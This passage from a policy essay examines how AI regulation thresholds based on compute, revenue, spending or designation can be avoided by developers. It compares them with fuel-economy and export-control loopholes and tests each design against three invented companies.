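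The EU's version gives inspectors more evidence. A national authority can ask for the assessment the provider wrote before the sale and compare it with the product's advertising, much as the customs court compared Ford's brochures with its rear seats. Under Article 80 of the Act, a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties faces a fine. Those duties do not apply to hiring software until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often authorities will ask for these assessments.

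## Rule designs that resist reclassification, and what each costs

A New York employer can escape the city's hiring-software law by giving a score slightly less weight, and a carmaker can get a car classified as a truck by adding all-wheel drive. Lawmakers can discourage such moves by charging for the harm directly, reducing what a company gains by crossing the threshold, or basing the rule on something harder to change. Each option closes some loopholes but usually makes companies less certain of their duties or gives officials more work.

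### Charging for the harm

A fuel tax is the same whether a vehicle counts as a car or a truck. In the earlier crossover example, choosing all-wheel drive lowered fuel economy from 28 mpg to 26 but helped the maker comply with CAFE. With a tax of 50 cents a gallon, that choice would add about $16 a year in tax for someone who drives 12,000 miles, and the maker would gain nothing. The tax also covers old vehicles and rises with every mile driven.

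Governments around the world have plenty of experience with fuel taxes. The main obstacle is political. Goldberg estimated that CAFE saved as much fuel as a 780% increase in the petrol tax would have, and drivers would notice an increase like that every time they filled up. A fuel tax can also create a loophole if it exempts some uses, since some of the fuel sold tax-free for farming, for example, will end up in family cars.

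The nearest equivalent for AI is to make developers pay for the damage their models cause. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have done this in part. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the Attorney General sue for damages if they did not. Unlike ordinary liability law, it would have applied only above a compute threshold, so a developer could have escaped it by distilling a smaller model.

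Liability works badly for rare disasters. A start-up with $100 million in assets that causes $2 billion of damage can pay for at most 5% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compensation is also paid after the disaster, too late to warn anyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier AI rules, at least for now, is arguably to help officials and the public understand the risks in advance.

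### Making the line matter less

Lawmakers can keep the line between two categories but narrow the difference in how the rules treat them. In the crossover example, the target was 30 mpg for a car and 25 mpg for a truck of the same size. Under the old fine of $5.50 for each tenth of a mile per gallon, a fleet made up only of the 26-mpg version would owe $220 per vehicle as cars and nothing as trucks. If the truck target were 29 mpg, the fleet would owe $165 per vehicle as trucks, so classifying them as trucks would save only $55 per vehicle.

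Keeping the standards for two categories close together burdens the products that the lighter treatment was meant for, since a pickup that hauls gravel would have to meet nearly the same target as a family car. Regulators also have to keep the standards close as they change. NHTSA's 2006 curve brought the smallest trucks near the car standard, but the gap opened again when cars got a stricter curve.

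Extending some light duties to AI models below the threshold would narrow the gap with little added burden. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, according to the copy of the law published by AGORA. If every developer had to report such incidents, most would have nothing to report in a normal year. The state would hear about accidents involving distilled and fine-tuned models, and developers would gain a little less by staying under 10^26 FLOP.

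Lawmakers can also divide one large notch into several small ones. Suppose a law costs a developer $10 million a year once its model passes 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers could spread the requirements over three thresholds, so that $1 million of the annual cost starts at 10^25, another $3 million at 3 × 10^25 and the last $6 million at 10^26. A developer just over 10^26 would then save $6 million a year by trimming its model, rather than $10 million. However, developers just over the two lower thresholds would now have a reason to trim as well, as carmakers did near fuel-economy steps.

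A duty that increases gradually leaves no threshold to stay under. Testing is easier to scale this way than reporting. A law could require developers to spend 1% of a model's computing cost on safety tests, which would be $1.4 million for a $140 million training run. Cutting the run by 1% would then save only $14,000 in tests. Such a duty is only hypothetical, and the EU and the American states use thresholds instead. It would also invite a new kind of relabelling, because a developer could count ordinary product testing as safety testing.

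### Several triggers

A rule with several tests is harder to escape if meeting any one of them brings a product under the stricter treatment. The 2022 export controls covered only chips that reached limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, so Nvidia avoided them by lowering only the interconnect speed. If reaching either limit had been enough, Nvidia would have had to lower processing performance too. Under the American truck definition, meeting any one of several tests earns a vehicle lighter treatment, so each extra test gives manufacturers another way to avoid the stricter rules.

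The AI Act covers more models by setting two tests and requiring a model to meet only one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, so a model below it can still qualify.

The heavier duties in the American state laws apply only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains that SB 1047 also set two conditions for a model, more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

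Additional triggers also bring in harmless products. Heim and Koessler suggest considering the number of users alongside compute, so that the law covers the most widely used models. If user numbers alone could trigger the rules, a spelling assistant with 50 million users could face the same duties as a model that can help design a virus. The number of users is also unknown before release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on capability gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

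### Designating individual models

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The Commission must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*), as well as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

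These criteria cover much of what a compute count leaves out. A distilled model could qualify on its benchmark results, and the European Commission has said a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold from the systemic-risk rules if the provider shows that the model poses no systemic risk. It can therefore correct the threshold when it covers too much as well as when it covers too little. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

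Regulators have used similar powers elsewhere, with mixed results. The US government closed a gap in its published export limits by suddenly requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, but it reversed that decision three months later.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users, leaves the Commission less to decide. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, all of which had reported enough users (Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Roblox's own estimate was 46.6 million, only 3.6% above the threshold (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The Commission still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was, and classed it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer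 questions. It can withdraw a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a whole year.

Designating an AI model below the compute threshold will take more work, because no single figure is enough to decide it. The Commission has to notice the model and then justify the designation with evidence such as its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many users it has.

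### Revising the number

Regularly updating a threshold is better at correcting for drift than at preventing avoidance. The United States updates its merger-notification threshold every year, which keeps inflation from gradually bringing smaller deals under the rule, but deals still cluster just below each new figure.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but sets no date. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission had not committed to a new number, although experts and EU governments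 had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's purposes.

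A review can reasonably lead to a higher or lower threshold. Heim and Koessler count better algorithms as a reason to lower it. Evidence that models above the threshold pose little risk is a reason to raise it, as is cheaper computing that brings in smaller companies. Developers near the threshold will stress the reasons for raising it. In their analysis, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind doubt that a new number would be enough, because developers have changed how they train models as well as how efficiently they do it.

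### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a law could count computing costs alone.

A developer can't escape this trigger by distilling a model, because the costs of the teacher and the student count towards the same total. The definitions of a new model and a release also matter less. The rules could require a covered company to report regularly on any major new or dangerous abilities it finds in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would then make no difference whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from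 a model's properties, such as poor protection of valuable algorithms against spies.

American law regulates medicines product by product, but it already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. The revenue tests in the state AI laws are a partial version of this company-based approach, while a trigger based on AI spending is only a proposal.

A developer could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long had ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten frontier developers they count in the United States. French employers could declare 49 workers partly because inspectors paid little attention to the figure, but a regulator with ten companies to watch could check each one's accounts closely.

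Relabelling looks like a bigger weakness, because the sample text counts only work aimed at models with a wide range of abilities. A company that spends $1.1 billion on such work might describe $150 million of it as ordinary product engineering.

A spending threshold also misses a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining models.

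### Three developers

Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters.

The large firm has revenues of $30 billion and spends $4 billion a year on AI. It trained a teacher model, used only internally, with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and sells a student model whose own training took 6 × 10^24. The start-up has revenues of $20 million, spends $400 million a year, and sells one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fine-tuner spends $15 million a year. It takes a published model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, trains it with another 2 × 10^24, and sells the result.

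The table shows whether each rule would apply to the company for the model that it sells.

| Rule applies if | Large firm | Start-up | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took over 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| The model took over 10^26 FLOP and the company has revenues over $500 million | No | No | No |
| The company spends over $1 billion a year on AI | Yes | No | No |
| The model took over 10^26 FLOP or the company spends over $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
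| The company has trained any model with over 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model took over 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it | If designated | Yes | Only if its change is significant |
| The model causes harm through carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American states' heavier duties apply only above thresholds for both compute and revenue, a test that covers none of the three products. The large firm does need a risk framework for its private teacher model, and the start-up has the lighter duties. A test that required either high compute or high spending would cover both companies' products. The hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would also cover them, because it brings all of a developer's risky activities under the rules once the developer trains one model above 10^26 FLOP.

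The fine-tuner escapes every fixed compute, revenue and spending trigger in the table. Its model took 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU threshold, but the company added only 5% to the original compute, far below the EU's one-third guideline for becoming the provider of a modified model. SB 1047's test for fine-tuning would not have covered it either, because the company added only a fifteenth of the compute that test required. A threshold low enough to include it, at about $2.8 million of computing, would also include companies that adapt models for dentists or tax advisers. Regulators might well want to examine the model if it had been trained on virus research, but the compute would be the same as for a dental assistant. The Commission could take that difference into account, because it judges case by case whether a change is significant.

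### Bright lines or discretion

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a clear cutoff that covers only a few companies. They argue that governments have little technical expertise and should focus it on the most advanced systems. A small company could also tell from its accounts that the law did not apply to it. The AI Act covers more models and gives officials more discretion, so a low compute total doesn't guarantee an exemption.

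The better choice depends largely on how fast dangerous abilities spread. A rule that covers only companies that spend billions will miss very little if no one else can build a model that helps make a biological weapon, but it will miss more each year if other developers can distil that ability into a cheap model within months. The results from distillation and reasoning training suggest that some discretion is worthwhile, although they come mostly from tests of general language, mathematics and science rather than of dangerous abilities.

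Discretion is harder on small firms than on large ones. A large developer can easily afford lawyers and engineers to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A start-up has the same two weeks to notify the Commission but may have no in-house lawyers. If the Commission designates its model, the start-up must wait six months for a reassessment, and by then the model may no longer be competitive. Annex XIII sets a number for business users but gives no weights for the criteria, so a start-up can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

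Discretion also encourages lobbying, because a company gains by persuading the official who decides. Nvidia passed its Chinese customers' views on the H200 terms on to American agencies before the final rule. Companies lobby over fixed thresholds too, but once the legislature has chosen a number, an official can't waive it for a single company.

Unstated criteria are worse for companies than broad ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, a developer can neither build a model to meet the criteria nor show that officials misapplied them.

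Lawfare discusses an alternative that officials in the executive branch are considering, an industry body that would write and enforce binding rules under government supervision. Critics fear that developers would capture the body or that it would stifle them. Lawfare responds that the body's governance should be designed carefully, and companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

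A more complete compute count would leave less for officials to judge. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute used for teacher models and data curation. It also argues that developers could game the total if allowed to leave out repeated or abandoned training work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can settle such questions clearly enough. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A covered model might also help design a far more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

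A narrower designation power might keep much of the benefit of discretion while reducing its drawbacks. The regulator could be required to publish its reasons, and designation could at first require only tests and a report. A start-up whose harmless model was designated would then lose some weeks of staff time, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a designated model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. But a company with a dangerous model could keep selling it without the other safeguards until the tests were finished.
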